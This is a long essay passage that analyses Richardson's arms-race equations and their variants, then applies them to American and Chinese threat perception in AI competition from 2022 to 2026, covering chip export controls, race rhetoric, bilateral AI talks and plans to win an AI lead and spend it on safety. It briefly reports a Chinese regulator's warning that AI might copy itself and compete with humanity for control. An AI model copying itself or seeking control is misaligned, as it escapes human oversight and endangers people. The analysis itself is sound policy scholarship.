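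Arms stop changing when the terms on the right of each equation cancel out. The two sides return to that point after a disturbance only if ab is greater than kl. If the sides are alike, this means a must be greater than k, so that a side's own arms slow its building more than an equal amount of its rival's arms speeds it up. If k is greater, a small increase by either side leads to larger and larger ones, which can happen even if both sides are content. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness, and Jervis describes the security dilemma in the same way.

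To fit the equations to the budgets, Richardson assumed that the two alliances were alike and added their equations together. He also treated trade between them as a sign of goodwill that offset some of their arms. The combined equation predicts that total spending will grow each year in proportion to its excess over a threshold. The four year-to-year increases lay almost exactly on a straight line, which put the threshold at about £195 million and k − a at about 0.73 a year. At that rate the excess should double in slightly less than a year, and the last row of the table shows that it did.

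Richardson concluded that goodwill in 1909 was enough to offset £195 million of military spending, but that the alliances spent £199 million, and so the arms race began. This is hard to take literally, because the equation implies that the four governments would have gone on to disarm if they had spent 3 per cent less that year.

### What the fit leaves open

A straight line through four points is weak evidence, and the assumption that the alliances were alike is doubtful. France and Russia spent 37 per cent more than their rivals in 1909. Over the next three years they raised their spending by 26 per cent, while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by 12 per cent. In 1913 France and Russia raised their spending by only 15 per cent, while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by 31 per cent. Russia was rebuilding its forces after losing to Japan, and war broke out in the Balkans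 in 1912, so both sides had reasons to spend more that the equations omit.

Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that different processes could produce the same exponential growth in spending. Armed services and arms makers at home could keep pushing spending up, as Snyder's theory would suggest, or both sides could be responding to a third country. The meaning of the letters in the equations is also uncertain. Richardson thought of *a* as fatigue, but it could equally represent bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a government moves towards a target. The equations also leave out limits on what a country can afford, so the runaway growth they describe could end in bankruptcy instead of war.

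Later researchers have found little evidence that equations of this kind stay stable over time. According to Smith, India and Pakistan seemed to be one of the better fits from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. He also repeats a warning that the word "race" can mislead, because runners, unlike states in an arms race, know where the finish is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's later model of competition to build AI has a finish line, so its mathematics is different.

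Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they are a reasonable place to try out Pomeroy's theory, in which powerful people think less carefully. But the original equations leave out relative power, so a side reacts to its rival's arms in the same way whether it is ahead or behind.

### Rivalry and submission

Richardson tried two variants that do include relative power. In the first, which he called rivalry, a side reacts to the difference between its rival's arms and its own:

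dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

A side that is behind builds faster, and one that is ahead slows down, which is close to what most realists would expect of fear. However, an arms race of this kind always settles down. Multiplying out the bracket shows why: a side's own arms slow its building by a + K, which is always more than the K with which it reacts to its rival. Richardson had no doubt that rivalry had some effect, but he decided that it could not be an adequate description because arms races do occur. He was right to reject it as a complete explanation, but it could still be part of one, since a model with both ordinary fear and rivalry can produce a runaway race.

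The second variant allows for submission. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, counted only three great arms races in history. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. Three cases were too few for statistics, so he examined motives. Governments build arms in peacetime partly to frighten possible enemies into submission, and he reasoned that a theory should allow that this might work.

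His equations for this, which he had first published in 1939, add a measure of each side's submissiveness. With s as that measure, the usual form replaces the reaction ky with:

ky[1 − s(y − x)]

Suppose s is 0.01. A side whose arms are 20 units behind its rival's then reacts with 80 per cent of its normal strength. If it is 100 units behind, it does not react at all, and if it falls further behind, its rival's arms make it cut its own. A side that is ahead reacts more strongly than normal. If x is 20 units larger than y, the bracket is 1.2, so the stronger side reacts with 120 per cent of its normal strength.

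More than seventy years before Pomeroy's experiments, Richardson therefore had an equation in which a lead increases the leader's defensiveness. But he added the term to describe submission by the weaker side, and it affects the stronger side because he used the same expression for both. A model of submission alone could keep the bracket at 1 for whichever side is ahead.

### A lead that worries its holder

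A simpler way to study the effect is to add p(x − y) to the first of the original equations. If p is positive, being ahead makes the first country arm faster. If p is negative, a lead reassures it, and the new term is the same as Richardson's rivalry term. If the second country responds to the gap in the same way, its equation gains p(y − x), so being behind makes it arm more slowly when p is positive.

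The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Both countries have a reaction of k = 0.3 and a cost of a = 0.5. The first ends up with more arms because its grievance is 14, while the second's is 6. The table shows the levels at which their arms settle.

| Who responds to the gap | p | Leader's arms | Follower's arms | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 55 | 45 | 100 | 10 |
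| Both | 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Leader only | 0.3 | 70 | 54 | 124 | 16 |
| Follower only | 0.3 | 46 | 30 | 76 | 16 |
| Leader only | −0.3 | 48 | 41 | 89 | 7 |

In the third row, the leader's reaction to its rival is 0.3y and the new term adds 0.3x − 0.3y, so y cancels out. The leader's equation becomes 14 − 0.2x, which is zero when x is 70. The follower still reacts normally, and 0.3 × 70 + 6 equals 0.5y when y is 54.

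The effect on total arms therefore depends on whether the follower cuts back or keeps responding. If both countries respond to the gap, the leader builds 15 more units, the follower builds 15 fewer, and the total stays at 100. If the follower keeps reacting as before, the leader still goes up to 70, but the follower also builds more and the total rises to 124. If a lead reassures the leader, both countries end up with fewer arms than they otherwise would.

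When p equals k, y drops out of the leader's equation, so the follower could disarm completely and the leader would still settle at 70. If p is larger than k, the leader builds even more when the follower disarms, because the gap widens. Arms control with such a country would be very difficult, since the weaker side's concessions would bring no restraint in return.

When both countries respond, a large enough p also removes the balance. With these numbers, the gap settles at 8 divided by (0.8 − 2p), which is 10 when p is zero and 40 when p is 0.3. This level rises without limit as p approaches (k + a)/2, which is 0.4 here. Above that threshold, the gap never settles and keeps growing. In practice, the follower would run out of arms to cut. If its arms stop at zero, the leader's arms level off at 280 when p is 0.45 but never stop growing when p is 0.5 or more.

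Richardson's test could not have detected these effects. If both sides respond equally to the gap, adding the two equations cancels the new terms, because they are equal in size and opposite in sign. The budgets of 1909 to 1913 would therefore fit his line equally well whether p was large or zero.

Richardson's submission equation gives a result between these cases. With s = 0.01 and the same numbers, the two countries settle at about 56 and 40. The total falls slightly because the weaker side, facing a larger rival, cuts back more than the stronger side adds.

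### Which case is more realistic?

The experiments offer some support for the case in which relative power affects only the leader's fear. Among Pomeroy's American participants, strength raised perceived hostility but weakness hardly lowered it. If governments behave in the same way, a follower that fell further behind would remain almost as afraid and keep building. The Soviet Union kept building after 1961, when the United States had shown that it was ahead in missiles.

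However, a p of 0.3 is probably far too large. It makes the leader respond to its advantage as strongly as it responds to its rival's arms, whereas the effects in the experiments were small. With p at 0.03 for the leader only, the two countries settle at about 56 and 46, almost the same as with no effect. Nobody has estimated p for a real government, and effects measured in points on a survey scale do not translate into pounds or warheads. The term also assumes that fear rises steadily with the lead, which the experiments could not establish.

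It can also be hard to tell when a follower has given up. Smith describes an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator about military technologies with increasing returns, where each further investment is worth more than the last. The dominant side becomes more dominant in that technology, so its opponents have a reason to choose a different one, such as terrorism. A follower that switches stops adding to y but is still responding. Someone who counted only aircraft carriers would think that China and North Korea had given up, when China had built missiles and North Korea had built a nuclear bomb.

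### Slow reactions

Richardson's equations assume that governments react immediately, although budgets and factories take years. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, found that if both sides act on old information, a long enough delay makes an otherwise stable balance break down into oscillations. Their formula also corrects an earlier result that had put the critical delay three times too high.

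For the example above without p, the formula gives a critical delay of just under two years. With a longer delay, each side keeps building after it should have stopped, then cuts for too long, and the swings get bigger. If both sides respond to the gap with p = 0.3, the critical delay rises to nearly eight years, because the countries correct any disturbance more slowly and so overshoot less. If a lead instead reassures both sides just as strongly (p = −0.3), the critical delay falls to just over one year. Reassurance lowers the total only when the follower does not also respond to the gap. When both sides respond, as here, it makes the balance more sensitive to delay.

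But these results depend on Faria and Martynyuk's odd assumption that a country reacts late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. A finance ministry knows what its own army costs long before it knows what a rival is building. If countries felt their own costs at once and reacted late only to their rivals' arms, no delay could destabilize the original balance of 55 and 45, because a is greater than k. Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace becomes impossible beyond a certain reaction time is therefore too strong. Swings in arms levels also need not lead to war.

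### When others combine

Adding a third country can matter more than adding a delay. Suppose three countries each have k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, and each fears both of the others. Any two of them alone would reach stable arms levels, since 0.3 is less than 0.5. With all three, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so their arms grow without end. Real countries can also form alliances, and then the strength of the coalition against a leading state matters as well as how much each member builds.

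Davide Fiammenghi (2011) bases the "security curve" in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* on alliances. He thinks that as a state's relative power grows from almost nothing, its security, which he defines as its chance of survival, first rises, then falls, and finally rises again.

A weak state that becomes stronger is a more useful ally and a harder target, so its position improves. As it keeps growing, its allies have less need for it to become even stronger and worry more that it will control them. Some leave, and neutral states start to consider what would happen to them if it won. Beyond a point that Fiammenghi calls the security threshold, the state loses more security from departing allies and new enemies than it gains from its own growth. If it nevertheless becomes so strong that no coalition could beat it, opposition becomes pointless and other states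 join it instead. He calls this second point the absolute security threshold and gives Macedonia and Rome as examples of states this strong.

Germany illustrates the falling part of the curve. In 1887 Bismarck's alliances and agreements protected it, but by 1908 it was much stronger and less secure. France was also safer around 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, than in 1807, when Napoleon dominated much of Europe. Fiammenghi argues against counting the many smaller states that joined Napoleon, because a few determined great powers can endanger a leading state whatever states such as Denmark or Saxony do.

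On the falling part of the curve, leaders who see more threats are right, because their state's growth has provoked real opposition. Fiammenghi considers whether a dominant state can avoid this opposition by providing benefits to its opponents. Doing so would reduce fear much less in a country with a large p, because its own advantage would still alarm it.

The United States after 1991 does not fit the curve easily. No great-power coalition formed against it, which could mean it had passed the second threshold, or that most countries did not expect it to attack them. Either way, its leaders should have been fairly calm, so the curve cannot explain their alarm over Iraq in 2002. The curve also explains little about timing. Much of Germany's loss of security after 1887 came about because Bismarck's successors let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and a more careful government might have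 become just as strong without losing so much security.

A state past the first threshold can retreat to a safer position or try to pass the second, absolute threshold before its rivals stop it. Fiammenghi thinks a state may retreat if it lacks the resources or ambition to go on. A government that believes it is close to the absolute threshold has a reason to hurry, and its rivals have a reason to act before it gets there. Since nobody can see where that threshold lies, both sides may act on a guess.

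Nuclear weapons make the last part of the curve much harder to reach. A state today could be stronger than every possible coalition and still be unable to stop one much weaker country from killing millions of its people within hours, a danger Rome did not face from defeated enemies. To be secure in Fiammenghi's sense, the state would also need to be able to find and disable other countries' nuclear forces or block their missiles. Any progress towards that would give those countries a strong reason to build more weapons.

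## American and Chinese threat perception in AI competition, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can count AI capability the way Richardson added up military budgets or admirals counted battleships before 1914. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that assessments of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The United States has led China in AI since at least 2022, but the size of the lead depends on whether one compares AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots) or the chips that companies use to train and run them.

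### Months in models, years in chips

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared American and Chinese models using ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model scored 9.3 per cent higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024, but only 1.7 per cent higher in February 2025. These ratings measure what users like in a short conversation, which may have little to do with how well a model performs difficult or dangerous tasks.

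Epoch AI, a research group, combines many harder tests into one index. At the start of 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies do not release for download. Its four-month figure is not a measure of the American lead over China, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese. It would understate that lead if the best open model were American, and overstate it if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

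Later evidence is less exact. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint (2026), Chinese researchers said in September 2026 that they still trailed American companies by months or more. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI said it could match Mythos, the American company Anthropic's system for finding security flaws, released earlier that year. Z.AI was judging its own product, but if it was right, the gap at this task was at most about eight months.

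The American lead in chips is longer, and it depends on allies. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found that China's largest chipmaker was using a type of manufacturing process that its Taiwanese rival, TSMC, had introduced in 2018. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American chip policy, so he had a reason to say it was working. None of these estimates measures what either country's armed forces can do with AI.

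The table sets the news about the lead beside the main American decisions.

| Date | News about the lead | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2022 | China's chipmaking is about four years behind Taiwan's | Seek the largest possible lead; restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | Huawei has begun selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip | Tighten the 2022 rules; require licences for more than 40 other countries |
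| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matches a model that OpenAI announced four months earlier | Issue worldwide rules on chip exports, a week before DeepSeek's release |
| April 2025 | No major change | Restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May to July 2025 | Trump's AI adviser puts China three to six months behind | Withdraw the worldwide rules; let H20 sales resume; publish a plan for winning the race |
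| December 2025 | Nvidia is selling a newer generation of chips outside China | Allow sales to China of the H200, which is much faster than the H20 |
| November 2026 | Bessent puts Chinese chipmaking many years behind | Restrict the remote use of chips in other countries |

### Sullivan's speech and DeepSeek's release

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest account of the American aim in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A government with the old aim could tell when it had done enough, but the new aim had no upper limit. Jervis's argument that an arms race can die down does not cover such an aim, because it assumes that states have reasonable requirements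 for feeling secure.

This is consistent with a government's fear growing with its power, but Sullivan gave other reasons. He thought so many other technologies depended on advanced chips that the old approach no longer made sense. The United States and its allies had also cut Russia off from many advanced products after it invaded Ukraine earlier that year. Those controls seemed to work, and Sullivan called such measures a potential "new strategic asset" that could weaken an enemy's forces over time. Like Kagan's man with a rifle, an official who has just seen a measure succeed may want to use it again without being any more afraid.

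Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It named Chinese military modernisation and human rights abuses as the dangers. The controls came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November, so they were not a response to public alarm about chatbots.

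That alarm came after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. President Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, although he also said that cheaper AI could be a good thing. In April his government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China.

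The order of events supports the view that a leading country worries when its lead shrinks, as American officials did after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. It is also consistent with Zakaria's finding that politicians respond more to crises than to statistics. Chinese chatbots had been catching up in users' ratings for a year before R1's release, but few politicians had paid attention.

Americans could draw different policy conclusions from DeepSeek's success. The company had trained the model underlying R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which BIS restricted a year later. One could conclude that controls had failed to stop Chinese progress, or that they had been too loose and come too late.

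### Selling the second-best chip

In 2025 American officials were confident of their lead in chips, yet they mostly loosened the export controls. If American fear simply grew with the American lead, they should have kept tightening them. The government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July, three months after restricting them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that China would be buying only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. In December Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure BIS uses.

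The officials who made these decisions seem to have felt able to sell older chips because they had newer ones, which is close to the policy Sullivan had rejected. The decisions are evidence against a simple version of the claim that a lead makes a government more afraid of its rival. But a weaker version could still be true, because a government can fear a rival and still sell it chips to keep it dependent.

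The sales also fit poorly with the view that fear grows as the lead narrows. Chinese models were closer to American ones in 2025 than in 2023, yet controls loosened. In June 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China might be only three to six months behind. He was arguing against strict controls, which he thought would hand foreign markets to Chinese companies. Policymakers can thus cite a narrow lead as a reason to sell more chips as well as a reason to sell fewer.

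Chip controls are a poor measure of how threatened a government feels, because it can trade them for something else. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to China to negotiations over them. Even a government that greatly feared China might have allowed the sales if its factories were running out of magnets. Biden's and Trump's officials also disagreed about how to stay ahead, so a change in policy between 2024 and 2025 need not reflect a change in how dangerous China seemed.

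American officials talked about a race throughout this period. In July 2025, within days of the H20 decision, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which described the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. The administration proposed lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems to allies and better enforcement of chip controls. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan mentions some dangers but mostly lists gains the United States could make. It fits the claim that strong states have greater ambitions better than the claim that they are more afraid.

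### Who gains from talk of a race

The idea of a race was well established before DeepSeek's release. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as highly competent people. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation and Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors that examines technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. If such people promote fear of China for their own ends, the level of alarm may depend more on their lobbying than on the size of the US lead.

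There is plenty of evidence that fear of China is useful to American companies and politicians. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the government to protect its right to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that the race would be "effectively over" if only Chinese developers had free access to data. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls. Mint noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Two days later Trump blamed opposition to AI and data centres on a "conspiracy" that pleased only China. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said that China was going to win the race, at a time when he wanted fewer restrictions on his company.

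As in Snyder's account, each group had its own project and justified it by citing the same foreign danger. The Action Plan gave something to most of them. AI companies got a promise of lighter regulation, builders of data centres got faster permits, exporters got help abroad and supporters of chip controls got stricter enforcement.

However, Nvidia sought chip sales that Anthropic wanted to prevent, so corporate lobbying as a whole cannot explain why controls became looser in 2025 and tighter in 2026. An explanation based on lobbying would have to identify which companies had influence and when. A warning can also be sincere even if it serves a commercial interest, since someone who believes that China is dangerous may well choose to work for a company that competes with it.

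The evidence on AI consists mostly of speeches, regulations, interviews and lobbying documents, in which people have the most reason to exaggerate. Historians of earlier rivalries can check public speeches against secret records. Until officials' private papers on AI become available, it will be hard to say how much of their fear is real.

### Other countries' chips

American aims can widen even if American fear does not grow. In 2022, Sullivan described the policy as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. At first, the controls mainly restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and tools. By October 2023, BIS also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, because chips sold there might reach China.

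In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same day BIS warned companies around the world that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law, as it now tried to limit the spread of Chinese chips as well as American ones.

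The United States extended its chip restrictions again in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in data centres in other countries, and BIS (2026) said it was acting to prevent the use of such arrangements to get around existing restrictions. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this limit equals the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

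Several features of the rule extend American control over things that happen abroad:

- A foreign data centre may need permission to rent out chips that it already owns, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel will face disruption unless they already have American approval.
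- BIS had previously advised that it did not regulate the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore sees the rule as an apparent claim to wider authority.

Yet the same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licensing system and its controls on model weights. The United States now controls more of how foreign companies use chips, but in fewer countries than Biden's officials had planned.

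American chip controls expanded much as British territory did around the gateways of India. Each new control left a route around it, and officials extended the controls to close that route. BIS described the latest step as "a logical extension of existing controls", and a governor at the Cape could have justified annexing the next district in much the same way. The original aim of denying chips to China is enough to explain each step, even if no one had become more afraid. The United States could keep extending the controls because of its power. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American designs, software or equipment, so BIS can threaten to cut off future supplies to a data centre in Malaysia. Gilpin would expect a state to extend its control when it gives up so little by doing so.

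The purpose of the policy has also widened. In 2022 BIS mainly wanted to keep China from using American technology to strengthen its military and repress people. By 2025 the White House wanted American companies to dominate the world market and set its standards. Either a new president with different views about trade or the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT could explain much of that change.

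Domestic politics best explains the timing of the November rule. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also notes predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. None of this suggests a sudden change in the American lead.

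### Pomeroy's advice

Pomeroy warns, based on his research, that more American power would increase Americans' fear of China. Some Americans argue instead that their country should build up its power until it no longer needs to fear China. If Pomeroy is right, a larger lead in AI might make American officials more worried about China.

Some of what Bessent said in November 2026 fits this warning. Although he thought Chinese chipmaking was many years behind, he still saw a serious threat from "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he said the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. But cyberattacks are a real danger, and an official in a weaker country would also have reason to worry about them. A lead in models may also offer limited protection. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model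 Claude to attack about thirty organisations.

Pomeroy did not study AI. His experiments described the overall power of two countries and found only small effects. It is unclear whether a seven-month gap between two sets of models would make an official feel powerful, especially if he expected it to close. Neither his studies nor the earlier experiments on the military balance examined how AI policymakers' view of the lead affects the danger they perceive.

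Researchers could directly test whether perceived threat grows with relative power by giving officials different but plausible estimates of the American lead, such as four months and fourteen months, and then asking how threatening China's AI programme seems. They should also vary whether the lead is growing or shrinking, and ask about chips and models separately. Repeating the survey every year would show whether any effect lasts.

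### China's wider interests

If Pomeroy's argument applies generally, Chinese officials' interests and fears should have grown in the thirty years before 2022, because China's relative power grew greatly. Their list of interests did grow. In the early 2000s, they mostly used the phrase "core interests", which means matters on which China will not compromise, to refer to Taiwan. In 2009 Dai Bingguo, a senior foreign policy official, applied it to China's political system, its sovereignty and territory, and its continued economic and social development. A 2011 government white paper listed six core interests.

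China's official concept of national security also expanded. In April 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "comprehensive" concept covering eleven fields, including military, economic, cultural and ecological security. The list later grew to twenty, with additions such as space, the deep sea, the polar regions, overseas interests and AI. Xi said in 2014 that the internal and external factors affecting China's security were more complex than at any time in its history. But China had faced much greater military danger in the late 1960s, when it was poor and on bad terms with both the Soviet Union and the United States.

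A weaker China could have done little in some of the added fields, such as the deep sea and interests overseas, so their addition supports the claim that a stronger state finds more to protect. The longer list is weaker evidence that China came to fear foreign countries more. Xi put political security, and therefore Communist Party rule, at the centre of the concept, so the party may have added fields because it was worried about its own citizens.

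A longer list need not mean more aggressive conduct either. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined the events that had convinced many Americans that China became newly assertive in 2010, and found that much of this behaviour was not new, except in the South China Sea. American journalists and experts had repeated the claim of new assertiveness to each other. They had also repeated a report that Chinese officials had declared that sea a core interest, for which Johnston found little good evidence. He published before China began building large artificial islands there, so his findings don't cover what happened later. They are still a reason to be careful about claims that Chinese aims grew as fast as American alarm.

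China is the weaker side in AI, and its leaders acknowledge this. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo to face up to the gap and work harder to close it. According to Mint, the Chinese government reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it. The orthodox view would predict this response, because an American advance had made China relatively weaker.

Researchers at Chinese AI companies seem less worried than their American counterparts that AI itself could cause a catastrophe. Some told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed remote because the technology was still immature. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American companies may see more dangerous things because their systems are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of evaluating AI's effects on society.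 These researchers were less afraid of the technology, not necessarily of the United States, so their views do not prove that weakness makes a country feel less threatened.

Chinese officials describe AI as dangerous. In 2025 the internet regulator warned that AI might one day copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed AI's threats to party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, and thought they would be worse if foreign adversaries exploited the technology. The foreign ministry nevertheless dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" by a country trying to hold back a rival. That suspicion is easy to understand, since a general slowdown would leave the United States ahead.

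In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This criticized American chip controls, although his own government counts AI among its twenty fields of security. Each government treats its own broad definition of security as prudent and its rival's as a pretext, much as Nicholson did with British and Russian railways in Seistan.

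The controls have also given China a reason to reduce the dependence that makes them effective. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. If they succeed, the United States will have less leverage over them.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. However, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that it would spend two years focusing on AI that can improve itself, while also investing heavily in safety. This is a company's plan rather than the government's, but American officials are likely to notice it.

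### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. Trump then received Xi in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese one that calls it AI.

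An incident channel would be useful only if both governments learned of incidents in time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most cooperation the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

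On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce the risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was meant to cover testing methods and a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. On 15 November BIS released the rule on remote access that Bessent's department had helped write. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

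The meeting was friendly but produced little in writing. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI's safety risks and human control but not military uses. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

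The commitment would go further than the one Xi made with Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leading country would also give up little, because the commitment would not affect the chip controls or the competition between companies. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

UDN reported that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, described the meeting as upcoming. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

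## Plans to win an AI lead and spend it on safety

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve so quickly that superintelligence might soon follow, a process called an intelligence explosion. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Because he feared a dictatorship with such a lead could make its rule permanent, he wanted the United States to compete hard to stay ahead of China.

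Aschenbrenner argued for competing partly on safety grounds. In his view, researchers would need time during an intelligence explosion for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. It could also use its position of strength to negotiate an international safety regime. If the safety work took four months, a country with a twelve-month lead could stop to do it and still be eight months ahead, but with a two-month lead the United States would have to skip half the work or let China overtake it.

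Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and his hope that this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the Soviet collapse.

By September 2026 Amodei was also asking companies to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier": independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei still wanted American chip controls, so his plan was close to Aschenbrenner's in practice. The controls would preserve the lead over China, and American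 companies would give up some of it by moving more slowly.

### What the plan asks of a leader

Aschenbrenner's plan will work only if the leading country feels and acts in particular ways.

- It must know roughly how far ahead it is.
- Once ahead, it must feel safe enough to slow down. If its fear grows with its lead, it may keep deciding that the lead is not yet healthy.
- It must prefer to spend the time on safety rather than on weapons or profits.
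- Someone must be able to spend the lead. If two American companies are level with each other, neither can stop safely, however far behind China is.
- Its rival must not attack, steal the technology or take bigger risks to catch up while the leader slows down.
- It must offer terms that a weaker rival can accept.

Amodei's proposal for companies to agree on a pace addresses the fourth condition. Pomeroy's research calls the second condition into question, and a simple mathematical model can show how much damage a more fearful leader would do.

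### A race between two teams

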